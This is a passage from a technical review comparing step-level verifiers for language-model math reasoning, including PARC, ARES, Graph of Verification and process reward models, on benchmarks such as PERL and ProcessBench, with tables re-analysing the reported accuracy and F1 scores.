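The ARES experiment with a process reward model also suggests caution. On ten-step ClaimTrees chains, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 0.594 when used in its usual way and 0.733 as the entailment model inside ARES. But it reached 0.715 in a plain full-context check, so most of the improvement came from asking about one step at a time.

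In a last experiment, the researchers used the scores to choose between the original and altered versions of each PRMBench solution. Based on the final step's score alone, ARES chose the original 66% of the time, and the next best method 31%. Random choice would get 50%, so the figures below that probably mean that many pairs tied and the researchers counted ties as failures. ARES gives graded scores, which would tie less often. Averaging the scores of all the steps worked better for both ARES (73%) and the full-context check (79%).

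### Cost and calibration

At 265 samples, a ten-step chain could take 2,650 calls to the entailment model, compared with 30 for PARC. But many samples contain the same premises, and ARES reuses their scores, so the experiments used between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number of calls. If every score is 0 or 1 and every base claim is kept, one call per step is enough. Loosening the tolerance to ε = 0.4 reduces the number of samples to 17. This lowered macro-F1 from 0.640 to 0.595 on PRMBench, but by 0.021 or less on the other datasets.

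The scores also depend on calibration, meaning that about 80% of steps scored 0.8 should be correct. The seven phrases don't ensure this, because the researchers assigned the numbers by hand. Suppose the model rates each of five correct steps "Likely", and each depends entirely on the one before. The fifth step then scores 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. You et al. suggest better-calibrated entailment models as a remedy.

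ARES also takes the division into claims as given, so, like PARC, it can't separate a right claim from a wrong one in the same step. Assumptions are another problem because they don't need to follow from anything, such as "Suppose √2 is a fraction" at the start of a proof by contradiction. If the entailment model rejects that assumption as unsupported, the whole proof loses its premise.

An entailment model that never accepted a faulty step would keep errors out of the premises, but it may be very hard to learn. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) compares two ways of learning a verifier from a finite set of n candidates. If the learner may both accept faulty steps and reject correct ones, its number of mistakes grows at most with the logarithm of n. If it must never accept a faulty step, it makes at least n − 1 mistakes on some sets. For 1,024 candidates, the two bounds are about ten mistakes and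 1,023. The mistakes in the second case are all rejections of correct steps, and each would remove support from later steps in ARES.

### Are hard labels brittle?

You et al. call PARC's approach to propagated errors "brittle" and contrast their graded score with a "brittle binary label". The criticism is fair, because with a 3% false-alarm rate, PARC mislabels the last of seven correct steps about 19% of the time, and its label doesn't indicate any uncertainty. If an entailment model instead gave each of those steps 0.97, the last would score 0.97⁷, or 0.81, and pass.

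This helps only when the entailment model's scores reflect its uncertainty. If it gives a correct step a score of 0, ARES drops that step from every sample, and the later steps that need it fail as they do in PARC. Grading made little difference on ClaimTrees, where the yes-or-no version of ARES scored within 0.03 of the graded one at every length and scored higher at five and ten steps. You and colleagues note that soundness is unusually clear-cut in that dataset, so grading may help more with ambiguous text. They didn't test PARC, so there is no direct evidence for the charge against it.

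*When the Chain Breaks* tested a pipeline with PARC-style links and hard verdicts on 13 DeltaBench chains. The pipeline found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. A single yes-or-no prompt to GPT-5 found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of those it flagged were faulty. The pipeline's false alarms may come from the formal logic solver that checks each step rather than from the links, because the solver rejects any small leap or unstated assumption.

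In its display, hard labels can keep more information than a single ARES score does. The colour of a step gives the verdict on the step itself, and a red outline marks a faulty premise, so a reader can see when a step is correct in itself but rests on an error.

### Probabilities for breaking and repairing a chain

*Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines* (2026) also passes uncertainty from step to step, through the planning, evaluation and writing stages of a question-answering system. It uses a network in which each stage's chance of success depends on the stages before it.

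Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, apply the idea to reasoning steps. They train a process reward model to estimate two probabilities for each step. The break probability is the chance that the step introduces an error into reasoning that was valid until then. The repair probability is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

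gₜ = gₜ₋₁ × (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁) × repairₜ

and g₀ = 1. For the pencil chain, suppose step 1 has a break probability of 0.9, so g falls to 0.1. If steps 2 and 3 each have break and repair probabilities of 0.02, g stays near 0.13. If the model then writes "Wait, 12 × 8 is 96, so the revenue is $48", with a repair probability of 0.9, g rises to about 0.91.

A high break probability indicates a native error. But g describes the state of the whole chain, so the correct cost in step 2 gets about the same low value as the revenue in step 3, which has a propagated error. ARES would score step 2 highly because it follows from the question.

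Gan and colleagues trained on a fifth of PRM800K, where the labels mostly stop at the first error and so include almost no examples of a repair. They added solutions labelled only by their final answer. When a chain contains a mistake but ends correctly, that label pushes the model to find a repair somewhere in it. Their model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, compared with 58.3 without the final-answer labels. Setting every repair probability to zero lowered the score only to 64.5, which is expected because ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error. The same change caused a larger drop, from 72.2% to 68.9%, when the process reward model guided a search for solutions.

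To test whether the two probabilities measured what they were meant to, Gan and colleagues needed steps that followed an error. They found few in public datasets, so they had Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of steps. Break scores were usually higher for steps labelled as introducing an error, and repair scores for steps labelled as fixing one, but the labels came from a model rather than people.

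## How much premise links improve error finding in math

Mukherjee and colleagues compared PARC with a full-context check on PERL, using seven models from 2024 as verifiers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, 32B and 72B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. In the full-context check, the model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, then labels that step as correct, a mathematical error, a logical inconsistency or an accumulation error. With PARC, the same model finds the premises and runs the two checks for native errors, and the program then assigns the propagated errors.

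A label counts as correct if it matches o1-preview's, with the two kinds of native error merged. The researchers calculate the share of correct labels in each chain, then average those shares across chains. This keeps one long chain with an early mistake and many propagated errors from outweighing several short chains.

This table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the full-context check to PARC.

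| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +5.9 | −5.3 | +4.2 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +10.6 | +5.7 | +9.0 | +7.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +14.8 | +9.7 | +9.5 | +12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +15.8 | +10.5 | +7.2 | +12.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +17.5 | +9.8 | +11.9 | +16.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +5.7 | +6.4 | +5.3 | +8.0 |
| GPT-4o | +11.3 | +9.9 | +4.4 | +10.0 |

In their abstract, Mukherjee and colleagues report gains of 6 to 16 points. Rounded to whole points, 22 of the 28 results fall in that range, but all 28 range from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 17.5. The average gain is 8.9 points. The full-context check scored between 55% and 71%, and PARC scored between 55% and 82%.

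The paper also concludes that larger models benefit more. This is true within the Llama and GPT families, but Qwen 2.5 7B gained about as much as the 32B version, and more on average than GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B.

### Most of the gain is in propagated errors

For two models, Mukherjee and colleagues break down the accuracy by type of step on the GSM8K chains with wrong answers.

| Model and method | Correct steps | Native errors | Propagated errors | Average |
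|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, full context | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, PARC | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o, full context | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o, PARC | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 | 65.2 |

The averages in the last column fit weights of about 34% for correct steps, 36% for native errors and 30% for propagated errors. With those weights, better labelling of propagated errors accounts for 13.7 points of Llama's 16.2-point gain and 9.5 points of GPT-4o's 11.4-point gain. If PARC had labelled propagated errors no better than the full-context check did, the overall gains would have been only 2.4 and 2.0 points.

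Even the improvement on native errors is hard to interpret, because PARC also rejected more correct steps. A verifier that simply flagged more steps as errors would show the same pattern. The signal detection measure d′ estimates how well a detector separates two classes, regardless of how readily it flags errors. For native errors versus correct steps, d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.9 for Llama and stays at 1.7 for GPT-4o. The comparison is a little unfair to PARC, since its accuracy on correct steps also drops when the program wrongly passes on an error label. Still, these figures provide no evidence that PARC made either model better at distinguishing native errors from correct steps.

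Propagated errors remain the hardest type for PARC, partly because the program can label a step as a propagated error only if the model has caught an error in an earlier step it depends on. Llama missed a quarter of the native errors in these chains and GPT-4o missed nearly half, which left many propagated errors without a flagged source.

### Why the cause of the gain is unclear

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the narrower context, arguing that a model is less likely to call everything correct when unrelated steps don't distract it. But their experiment changes several things at once.

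| | Full-context check | PARC |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model sees | the question and every earlier step | the step alone, then the question and the premises |
| Judgement it makes | one choice among four labels | two separate yes-or-no checks |
| Source of the propagated label | the model picks it | the program assigns it from the links |
| Calls per step | 1 | 3, including premise finding |

In the pencil chain, the program alone can raise the score from 60% to 100%. Suppose a full-context check finds the slips in steps 1 and 4 and accepts steps 2, 3 and 5 because each follows from earlier steps. The check has judged every step's own reasoning correctly, but it scores 60% because steps 3 and 5 should be labelled propagated errors. Running PARC's second loop on the same verdicts corrects those two labels.

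The full-context prompt makes this problem worse. One of its four labels is accumulation error, but the system prompt includes the instruction "Focus ONLY on whether the current step is valid". A propagated error is a valid step, so a model that follows this instruction literally will answer "correct". The full-context scores of 12% and 13% on propagated errors may therefore reflect confusing instructions as much as failure to notice the earlier mistake. The scores also don't separate the mislabelled steps that the model accepted from those it called native errors.

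A fairer comparison would run the full-context check and then apply the second loop to its verdicts. Mukherjee and colleagues report three conditions (full context, the model's own premises and the reference premises), and none of them does this. Their results therefore don't isolate the effect of the narrower context.

By a rough estimate, the second loop could explain most of the gain. This assumes that each propagated error has a single source, that every premise link is correct, and that the full-context check accepts every propagated step as valid. The loop would then label a propagated error correctly whenever the check had caught its source. At the full-context rates for native errors, this would happen 61% of the time for Llama 3.1 70B and 48% for GPT-4o, slightly above PARC's rates. These assumptions are generous. The true figures would be lower if the full-context check had labeled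 many propagated steps as native errors, because the loop would not have changed those labels.

Ling and colleagues came closer to a clean test by comparing verification using every earlier statement with verification using only the cited ones. Most of the gain came from accepting more valid chains, whereas the models in PERL accepted fewer correct steps. If removing irrelevant text had a consistent effect, acceptance should have moved in the same direction in both experiments, so the difference probably comes from the prompts or the models.

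### The cost on chains with right answers

PARC lowered accuracy on chains with right answers in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and source. The exception was GPT-4o on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 98.3% to 99.8%. On MATH, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 90.6% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B.

These chains seem to contain very few real faults. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 100% on the GSM8K chains with the full-context check. That model accepted almost everything, so its perfect score probably means that o1-preview had labelled nearly every step as correct. The drops therefore come mostly from false alarms, or from labels that the program passed on from false alarms.

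Llama 3.1 70B's drop on MATH must come from the checks themselves rather than from extra premise links, because its accuracy was almost the same with the reference premises (78.1%). Competition solutions often skip intermediate working, and a model that sees a step without context may reject it because that working is missing.

The overall averages understate this drawback. About a third of PERL's chains have right answers, but the published averages are consistent with giving those chains only 15% to 20% of the weight, and the description of the metric doesn't explain why. The next table shows the average change across the four sources for each group of chains, the overall change with the three groups weighted equally, and the change in the published average.

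| Model | Wrong answer | Inserted errors | Right answer | Equal weights | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.8 | +10.3 | −32.0 | −5.0 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +14.1 | +8.3 | −8.5 | +4.6 | +8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +13.2 | +18.9 | −12.3 | +6.6 | +11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | +15.7 | +12.9 | −4.7 | +8.0 | +11.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +18.8 | +15.7 | −4.8 | +9.9 | +13.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +8.1 | +11.3 | −12.2 | +2.4 | +6.4 |
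| GPT-4o | +12.1 | +10.5 | −5.4 | +5.7 | +8.9 |

With equal weights, the average gain is 4.6 points, about half the published figure. Llama 3.1 8B does worse with PARC on all four sources. The larger models still improve, but the gain is smaller.

The right weighting depends on how many of the chains contain errors. On MATH, PARC raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 15.4 points on chains with wrong answers and lowered it by 18.3 points on chains with right answers. In a mix of those two groups, PARC would improve the model's accuracy only if more than 54% of the chains had wrong answers. For GPT-4o, the break-even point on MATH is 26%. When a strong model solves easy problems, the share of chains with wrong answers would be well below both thresholds.

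The verifiers that gained the most had rejected almost no steps when given the full context. With the full-context check, all three Qwen models scored at least 98% on right-answer chains from every source, but Qwen 2.5 7B scored 40.9% on wrong-answer GSM8K chains. Labelling every step in those chains "correct" would have scored about 34%. A stricter full-context prompt might have produced some of the same gains, but Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test one.

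### Reference premises and model-found premises

To see how much mistakes in premise finding lower accuracy, the researchers replaced each model's own premises with reference premises from o1-preview, which they call oracle premises. Here are the accuracies for the three models they highlight.

| Model and premises | GSM8K | MATH | Orca-Math | MetaMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, reference | 81.5 | 74.7 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
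| Llama 3.1 70B, its own | 81.9 | 75.5 | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reference | 80.6 | 79.5 | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, its own | 80.6 | 77.3 | 74.4 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o, reference | 78.7 | 76.8 | 75.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o, its own | 79.8 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 79.4 |

Across all seven models, replacing the model's own premises with the reference premises raised accuracy by only 0.9 points on average. In eight of the 28 comparisons, the model did better with its own premises. So for chains like these, a better premise finder would add little, and most of the remaining mistakes come from misjudging individual steps.

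Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the small difference to these models' high recall. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 7B missed more than a third of the premises on three of the sources, yet using the reference premises instead didn't improve its average score. On GSM8K it scored 69.7% with either set of premises, nearly 15 points above its full-context result. At least for this model, most of the gain doesn't seem to depend on having the right premises.

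One possible benign explanation is that many of the links the model missed were links to the question. The consistency check always includes the question, so it would have had the necessary text anyway. The overall recall figures don't distinguish between links to the question and links to earlier steps, and only a missed link between steps can stop the program from passing on an error label.

On the wrong-answer GSM8K chains, GPT-4o caught more native errors with the reference premises (60.0% vs. 55.1%) and accepted more correct steps (96.8% vs. 94.2%), but it labelled fewer propagated errors correctly (41.8% vs. 44.9%). Llama 3.1 70B shows the same small differences for correct steps and propagated errors. Extra links would have this effect because they help error labels spread.

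### Inserted errors and natural ones

All seven models were more accurate on chains with inserted errors than on chains with Llama 3.1 8B's own mistakes, on every source and with either method. The difference averaged 14 points for both the full-context check and PARC. With the full-context check, GPT-4o scored 75.3% on GSM8K chains with inserted errors and 53.8% on those with Llama's own mistakes.

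Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that tests with planted errors can make verifiers look better than they are. The warning is sensible, especially since GPT-4o rewrote the later steps to fit each planted error.

The inserted errors may not be the only reason for the difference. GPT-4o put them into solutions that Llama 3.1 8B had got right, so those problems are probably easier on average than the ones Llama got wrong. The mix of correct steps and propagated errors may also differ. A full-context check accepts about 96% of correct steps but labels only about 13% of propagated errors correctly, so it will score higher on a chain whose error comes late than on one whose error comes early, even if the two errors are equally hard to find. Comparing only native errors, on problems of similar difficulty, would show whether inserted errors are easier or harder to find.

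PARC's advantage was nearly the same for both kinds of error, averaging 12.7 points with natural errors and 12.6 with inserted ones.

### What labels from o1-preview can support

All these scores measure agreement with o1-preview. Two authors reviewed a sample of 71 cases and disagreed with its error labels in 5 of them (7%). Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from about 3% to 15%. The disagreements were mostly about whether a step was correct, and the two authors found no clear pattern in them.

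If the wrong labels are scattered at random, they lower both methods' scores and shrink the difference between them, so they couldn't produce Llama's 45-point improvement on propagated errors. A systematic bias would be more serious. For example, if o1-preview tended to call a step an accumulation error whenever the step used the result of an earlier mistake, its labels would favour a method that spreads error labels along links. If it sometimes accepted true conclusions drawn from false premises, its labels would count against that method. Five disagreements are too few to detect either bias.

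The finer comparisons are also limited by the number of chains, since each source contributes only about 50 to each group. If accuracy varies by around 30 points from chain to chain, the standard error for one model on one group is 30/√50, or about 4 points. A gain of 5 points on a single source could be chance, and so could all the differences between reference and model-found premises. The consistency of the gains across models is more convincing, although the 28 results aren't independent, because every model was tested on the same 607 chains with the same prompts.

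The labels are good enough to show that PARC marks many more propagated errors than this full-context prompt does and rejects more correct steps, but not to show whether one premise finder is a point or two better than another.

### Newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of the PERL experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have reused the method more than the dataset. *When the Chain Breaks* adopts PARC's premise-finding method, citing its 90% recall, but tests the pipeline on DeltaBench, not PERL. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* includes PARC as a baseline on ProcessBench. PARC identified the first error more often than a holistic check when both used either of two Qwen 2.5 models, but less often with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B.

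All seven verifiers in the PERL experiment are ordinary instruction-following models, not reasoning models, which write long working before they give a verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that reasoning at length helped even a small model. A 4-billion-parameter model trained without any step labels averaged an F1 of 77.7 on ProcessBench, and a version that reasons at length averaged 85.2, higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 in the same comparison.

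ProcessBench scores only the first error, so these results don't show how well such models label propagated errors. But a reasoning model given the full chain can trace a wrong number back to its source before it answers, which the verifiers of 2024 rarely seem to have done. If it does, it would recognise many more than 12% or 13% of propagated errors in the full-context check, and PARC would have much less room to improve on that check.

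## Checking against minimal premises or against everything verified so far

PARC shows the verifier only the step being checked and its premises. Other researchers prefer to include every step that has passed verification so far. The extra text may mislead the verifier, but leaving it out may remove something the verifier needs to judge the step.

### Reasons to show less

The worry about distraction goes back to experiments on problem solving. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school word problems, and the models of the time solved far fewer of them. Mukherjee and colleagues expect extra text to cause similar trouble when a model checks a step. The cases differ somewhat, because in an ordinary chain a premise filter mostly removes the working behind the premises rather than stray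 facts.

Consistent reasoning can also persuade a judge even when it is wrong. CoT-Pass@k measures problem solving by counting a solution only if its final answer is right and a language-model judge approves the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested three such judges. They took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two Qwen3.5 models for mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four altered copies of each. Every judge assessed each version three times. This table gives the percentage of solutions accepted by majority verdict.

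| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| One number in the middle changed | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| The answer changed wherever it appears | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

The solutions in the last row contain more errors than those in the row above, because the wrong value also appears in the working, yet two of the judges accepted them more often. When only the final answer changes, it contradicts the working, and a judge can detect that without checking any mathematics. Changing the value everywhere removes the contradiction. R1-distill, the judge that CoT-Pass@k specifies, instead accepted fewer of the consistent versions.

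Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that agreement between the working and the answer dominates the verdicts of the two larger judges. That seems too strong, especially for V4-Flash, which accepted 93% of the unaltered solutions but 25% of the consistently altered ones, although the working agrees with the answer in both. Changing only the final answer lowered V4-Flash's acceptance by 74.8 points, and restoring the agreement raised it by 6.5. For Qwen3.6, acceptance fell by 63.5 points and rose by 19.9. Consistency affects these judges' verdicts, but they evidently have other ways of recognising a wrong answer.

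This result counts mainly against the holistic check. A full-context check doesn't show the verifier any later steps, so agreement with the final answer can't influence it. But the context can still include an earlier mistake that makes a later one look right.

The row with one changed number may be more relevant to premises. No judge's acceptance rate dropped measurably. The solutions were long, with a median of 12,000 to 24,000 tokens (word fragments) on four of the five problem sets. A premise-only check would put the wrong number next to the few statements it should agree with, which should make the error easier to spot. Taşaltı and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't check by hand whether later steps used each altered number, so some changes may have had little effect on the solution.

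### Reasons to show more

The argument against checking only minimal premises is that a program can't reliably find them. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls premise extraction fragile, particularly in loosely written prose where it is unclear what a sentence relies on. A missing premise can make a correct step look unsupported, as it did in the rainfall problem.

Using minimal premises doesn't avoid the long text altogether, either, because PARC's model reads the question and the whole solution up to a step to find that step's premises. If long text distracts models, it can also cause the premise finder to miss a premise, which the verifier then has no way to recover.

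### How Graph of Verification works

Graph of Verification (GoV), which Fang and colleagues posted in 2025 and published at the AAAI conference in 2026, lets the user choose the size of the unit to check, from a single calculation to a whole paragraph. The user also chooses how much earlier text to show with it, from the direct premises to everything accepted so far.

GoV first arranges the steps in a topological order, an order in which each step comes after its premises. The pencil chain has three such orders, because steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 must keep their sequence but step 2, the cost of the boxes, can come anywhere before step 4. The verifier then checks the steps in the chosen order. A step counts as true if all its premises are true and the verifier accepts the step given the text it receives. PARC uses the same condition for a "correct" step.

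Unlike PARC, GoV stops at the first failure. On the pencil chain, it rejects step 1 for the miscount, which identifies one error origin. It doesn't label steps 2 to 5, so it misses both the propagated error in the revenue and the separate error in the subtraction.

Stopping at the first rejected step helps a method that shows the verifier everything so far, because the text shown never includes a rejected step. It may still include a mistake that the verifier missed. If GoV accepted the 98 pencils, its prompt for step 3 would list step 1 under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps". The verifier would probably accept the revenue, reject the subtraction and name step 4 as the first error.

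The order in which GoV checks steps can also affect which error it reports. If the pencil chain had a wrong cost in step 2 as well as the miscount in step 1, GoV would report whichever it checked first. Its experiments avoid this problem by checking steps in the order they were written.

To check larger units, GoV groups neighbouring steps into blocks. Each block should be a complete piece of reasoning, and no step may depend on a later block. A block's premises are the premises of all its steps, minus those inside the block. If steps 3 and 4 of the pencil chain formed one block, its premises would be the question, the pencil count and the cost. A rejection would show that the block contains an error, but not which step contains it. When the whole chain is one block, GoV becomes a holistic check.

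Fang and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about snowshoes for six sled dogs at $12 a pair. A model correctly counts 24 legs, then claims in its third paragraph that each pair is for one leg, and arrives at $288. Their holistic check approved the whole solution. GoV accepted the first two paragraphs, rejected the third because a pair covers two legs, and stopped.

### Number triangles

In their first experiment, Fang and colleagues used number triangles, in which every link is explicit. A triangle starts with N four-digit numbers. Each new row contains the sums of neighbouring numbers in the row above, until one number remains. With N = 8 this takes 28 additions. A program generated 500 triangles for each size and, with probability one half, changed a single digit in one of the sums. In the paper's example, 22,218 + 21,091 becomes 43,209 instead of 43,309. A sum in the next row that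 correctly adds 43,209 to its neighbour is a propagated error.

The verifier had to accept a correct triangle or find the first wrong sum in a faulty one. GoV checked each addition in a separate call. This table gives F1 scores for the smallest and largest of the four Qwen models.

| Model and method | 1 addition (N = 2) | 6 (N = 4) | 15 (N = 6) | 28 (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, holistic | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
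| Qwen2.5-7B, GoV | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, holistic | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GoV | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

Each addition takes the same effort to check however large the triangle is, but a larger triangle gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. A verifier that is right about 99% of sums would pass only 0.99²⁸, or 75%, of correct triangles with 28 additions. The 72B model must have been far more accurate than that, but Llama 3.3 70B apparently wasn't. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* reports that GoV's F1 with Llama fell from 99.4 with one addition to 46.6 with 28. The paper gives no holistic score for Llama on this task, so dividing the work may still have helped.

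The triangles show how well isolated checks work when the links are already known, but they don't test whether a method can find premises. Each equation contains both numbers it needs, so GoV's prompt contains little more than the equation and a request to verify it, which makes it close to PARC's mathematical check.

The holistic verifier also wrote much less. By Fang and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-32B, it used about 150 tokens per triangle, compared with nearly 2,800 for GoV. That is too few to redo many five-digit additions. The prompt asked it to review each part, but requiring it to write out every sum might have narrowed the gap without any splitting.

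### The ProcessBench comparison

The second experiment used ordinary mathematical prose from ProcessBench, where the task is to locate the first error. Zheng and colleagues collected its solutions from twelve models. Because the models break lines in different places, they had Qwen2.5-72B re-divide every solution into more even paragraphs, each meant to be a complete step. Fang and colleagues used three of the four parts: 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, 1,000 from MATH and 1,000 from Olympiads.

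ProcessBench measures correct accuracy, the share of fault-free solutions that the verifier accepts, and error accuracy, the share of faulty solutions whose first wrong paragraph it names exactly. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × correct accuracy × error accuracy / (correct accuracy + error accuracy)

A verifier that accepts everything has 100% accuracy on correct solutions but an F1 of zero. A verifier gets no credit for identifying the paragraph just after the first error, or for labelling later steps.

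GoV treated each paragraph as a block and showed every earlier paragraph it had accepted. Fang and colleagues compared this with PARC and a holistic check (all figures are percentages):

| Model and method | GSM8K correct | GSM8K error | GSM8K F1 | MATH correct | MATH error | MATH F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, holistic | 66.3 | 36.7 | 47.3 | 63.8 | 23.7 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PARC | 60.1 | 38.6 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
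| Qwen2.5-7B, GoV | 89.1 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 80.7 | 41.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, holistic | 97.9 | 43.0 | 59.8 | 95.6 | 33.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, PARC | 95.9 | 55.1 | 70.0 | 86.9 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GoV | 94.3 | 66.6 | 78.1 | 89.1 | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, holistic | 98.4 | 61.4 | 75.6 | 91.9 | 45.3 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, PARC | 97.8 | 59.7 | 74.1 | 86.7 | 53.9 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GoV | 98.9 | 67.6 | 80.3 | 90.3 | 64.4 | 75.2 |

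GoV has the highest F1 in all six comparisons. PARC clearly beats the holistic check on MATH, but on GSM8K it does so only with the 32B model. Fang and colleagues give no PARC results for the Olympiad problems. Across all six models they tested, GoV's average lead over the holistic check was about 10 points on GSM8K, 16 on MATH and 14 on the Olympiad problems. The exception to this lead was Llama 3.3 70B on GSM8K, where the two methods tied at 78.6.

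The holistic scores come from a single deterministic reply. Zheng and colleagues also report scores for the majority verdict of eight replies. Voting raises Llama's GSM8K score to 82.9, above GoV's, but raises Qwen2.5-32B's MATH score only from 49.4 to 53.1, far below GoV's 72.7.

Fang and colleagues also write that GoV consistently beats trained process reward models of the same size, but in their own table Skywork-PRM-7B scores 70.8 on GSM8K, compared with 58.0 for GoV with the 7B model. The table leaves out the 7-billion-parameter process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K. That model scores 68.2, 62.6 and 50.7 on the three parts, compared with 58.0, 55.0 and 42.9 for GoV with the 7B model.

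### Two sets of PARC figures

Fang and colleagues copied the PARC scores from a public rebuttal by Mukherjee and colleagues because PARC's code wasn't available at the time.

At least one pair of these scores can't be correct for the full GSM8K part of ProcessBench, which has 193 fault-free solutions and 207 faulty ones. Qwen2.5-72B is listed at 97.8% on the fault-free solutions, but accepting 188 of the 193 gives 97.4% and accepting 189 gives 97.9%. The error accuracy of 59.7% is also impossible with 207 solutions. The rebuttal may have excluded some solutions for which PARC gave no usable reply, or the figures may contain a mistake.

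*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, which introduced a competing method in September 2026, includes new runs of PARC and GoV on GSM8K. With Qwen2.5-72B, PARC had a correct accuracy of 75.1% and an error accuracy of 68.6%. This second version of PARC was much stricter than the one in the rebuttal. It rejected 48 of the 193 fault-free solutions, but would have rejected about four at the rebuttal's rate. The difference is too large to be chance, so the prompts or some other part of the procedure must have changed.

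The paper gives the two accuracies, from which these F1 scores follow:

| Model | Holistic | PARC | GoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.6 | 68.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.1 | 71.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.4 | 74.3 | 79.1 |

PARC's F1 is slightly lower than in the rebuttal, because its higher error accuracy offsets most of the extra false alarms. Its F1 nearly matches the holistic check's with DeepSeek-V3.2 but is well below it with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama. GoV's scores are within two points of the original scores wherever the models overlap, and GoV beats PARC with all four models.

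The figures in the holistic column are less certain. According to the paper, they follow ProcessBench's official leaderboard, but they match neither the single-reply nor the voting results that Zheng and colleagues published.

### Was it the unit or the context?

GoV's two experiments differ in both the unit checked and the context provided. On triangles, GoV checked single sums with minimal context, while on ProcessBench it checked paragraphs with all the accepted text. Fang and colleagues didn't try the other two combinations, so their results can't separate the effect of the unit from that of the context.

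The GoV paper attributes GoV's lead over PARC to both the units it checks and the context it provides for each check, but the units were probably the same. ProcessBench divides its solutions into paragraphs and requires a paragraph number as the answer. PARC keeps a chain's existing divisions, so it most likely checked the same paragraphs as GoV. That leaves the context and the prompts as the main differences.

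In this setting, GoV is a full-context check that stops at the first rejection. PARC beat a similar baseline on PERL. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of PARC's gain on PERL came from propagated errors, which ProcessBench ignores. GoV also uses a different prompt, which has its verifier think step by step and answer only "correct" or "incorrect" instead of choosing among four labels.

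In the September rerun, PARC's biggest problem with three of the four models was false alarms. A fault-free GSM8K solution has about five paragraphs, and the verifier must accept all of them. If false alarms are independent, PARC's correct accuracy of 75.1% with Qwen2.5-72B implies that it wrongly rejected about 5% of paragraphs. GoV's 97.4% implies about 0.5%.

Fang and colleagues blame missing premises, which would cause false alarms. But reference premises barely improved accuracy on PERL, which suggests another cause. PARC also tests each step twice, so it has two chances to reject a correct one. A single premise-only check with GoV's prompt might do much better, but neither paper tried one.

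Ling and colleagues ran the closest thing to a clean test, and their results favoured showing only the cited premises. But GPT-3.5 had cited those premises while writing in a format designed for citing them, so the test didn't cover free-form prose.

Medical explanations are a better test of whether loose prose defeats premise finding. The September paper also ran both methods on 450 medical reasoning chains, half of them with a planted error. Its accuracies give these F1 scores:

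| Model | PARC | GoV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.1 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7 | 21.8 |

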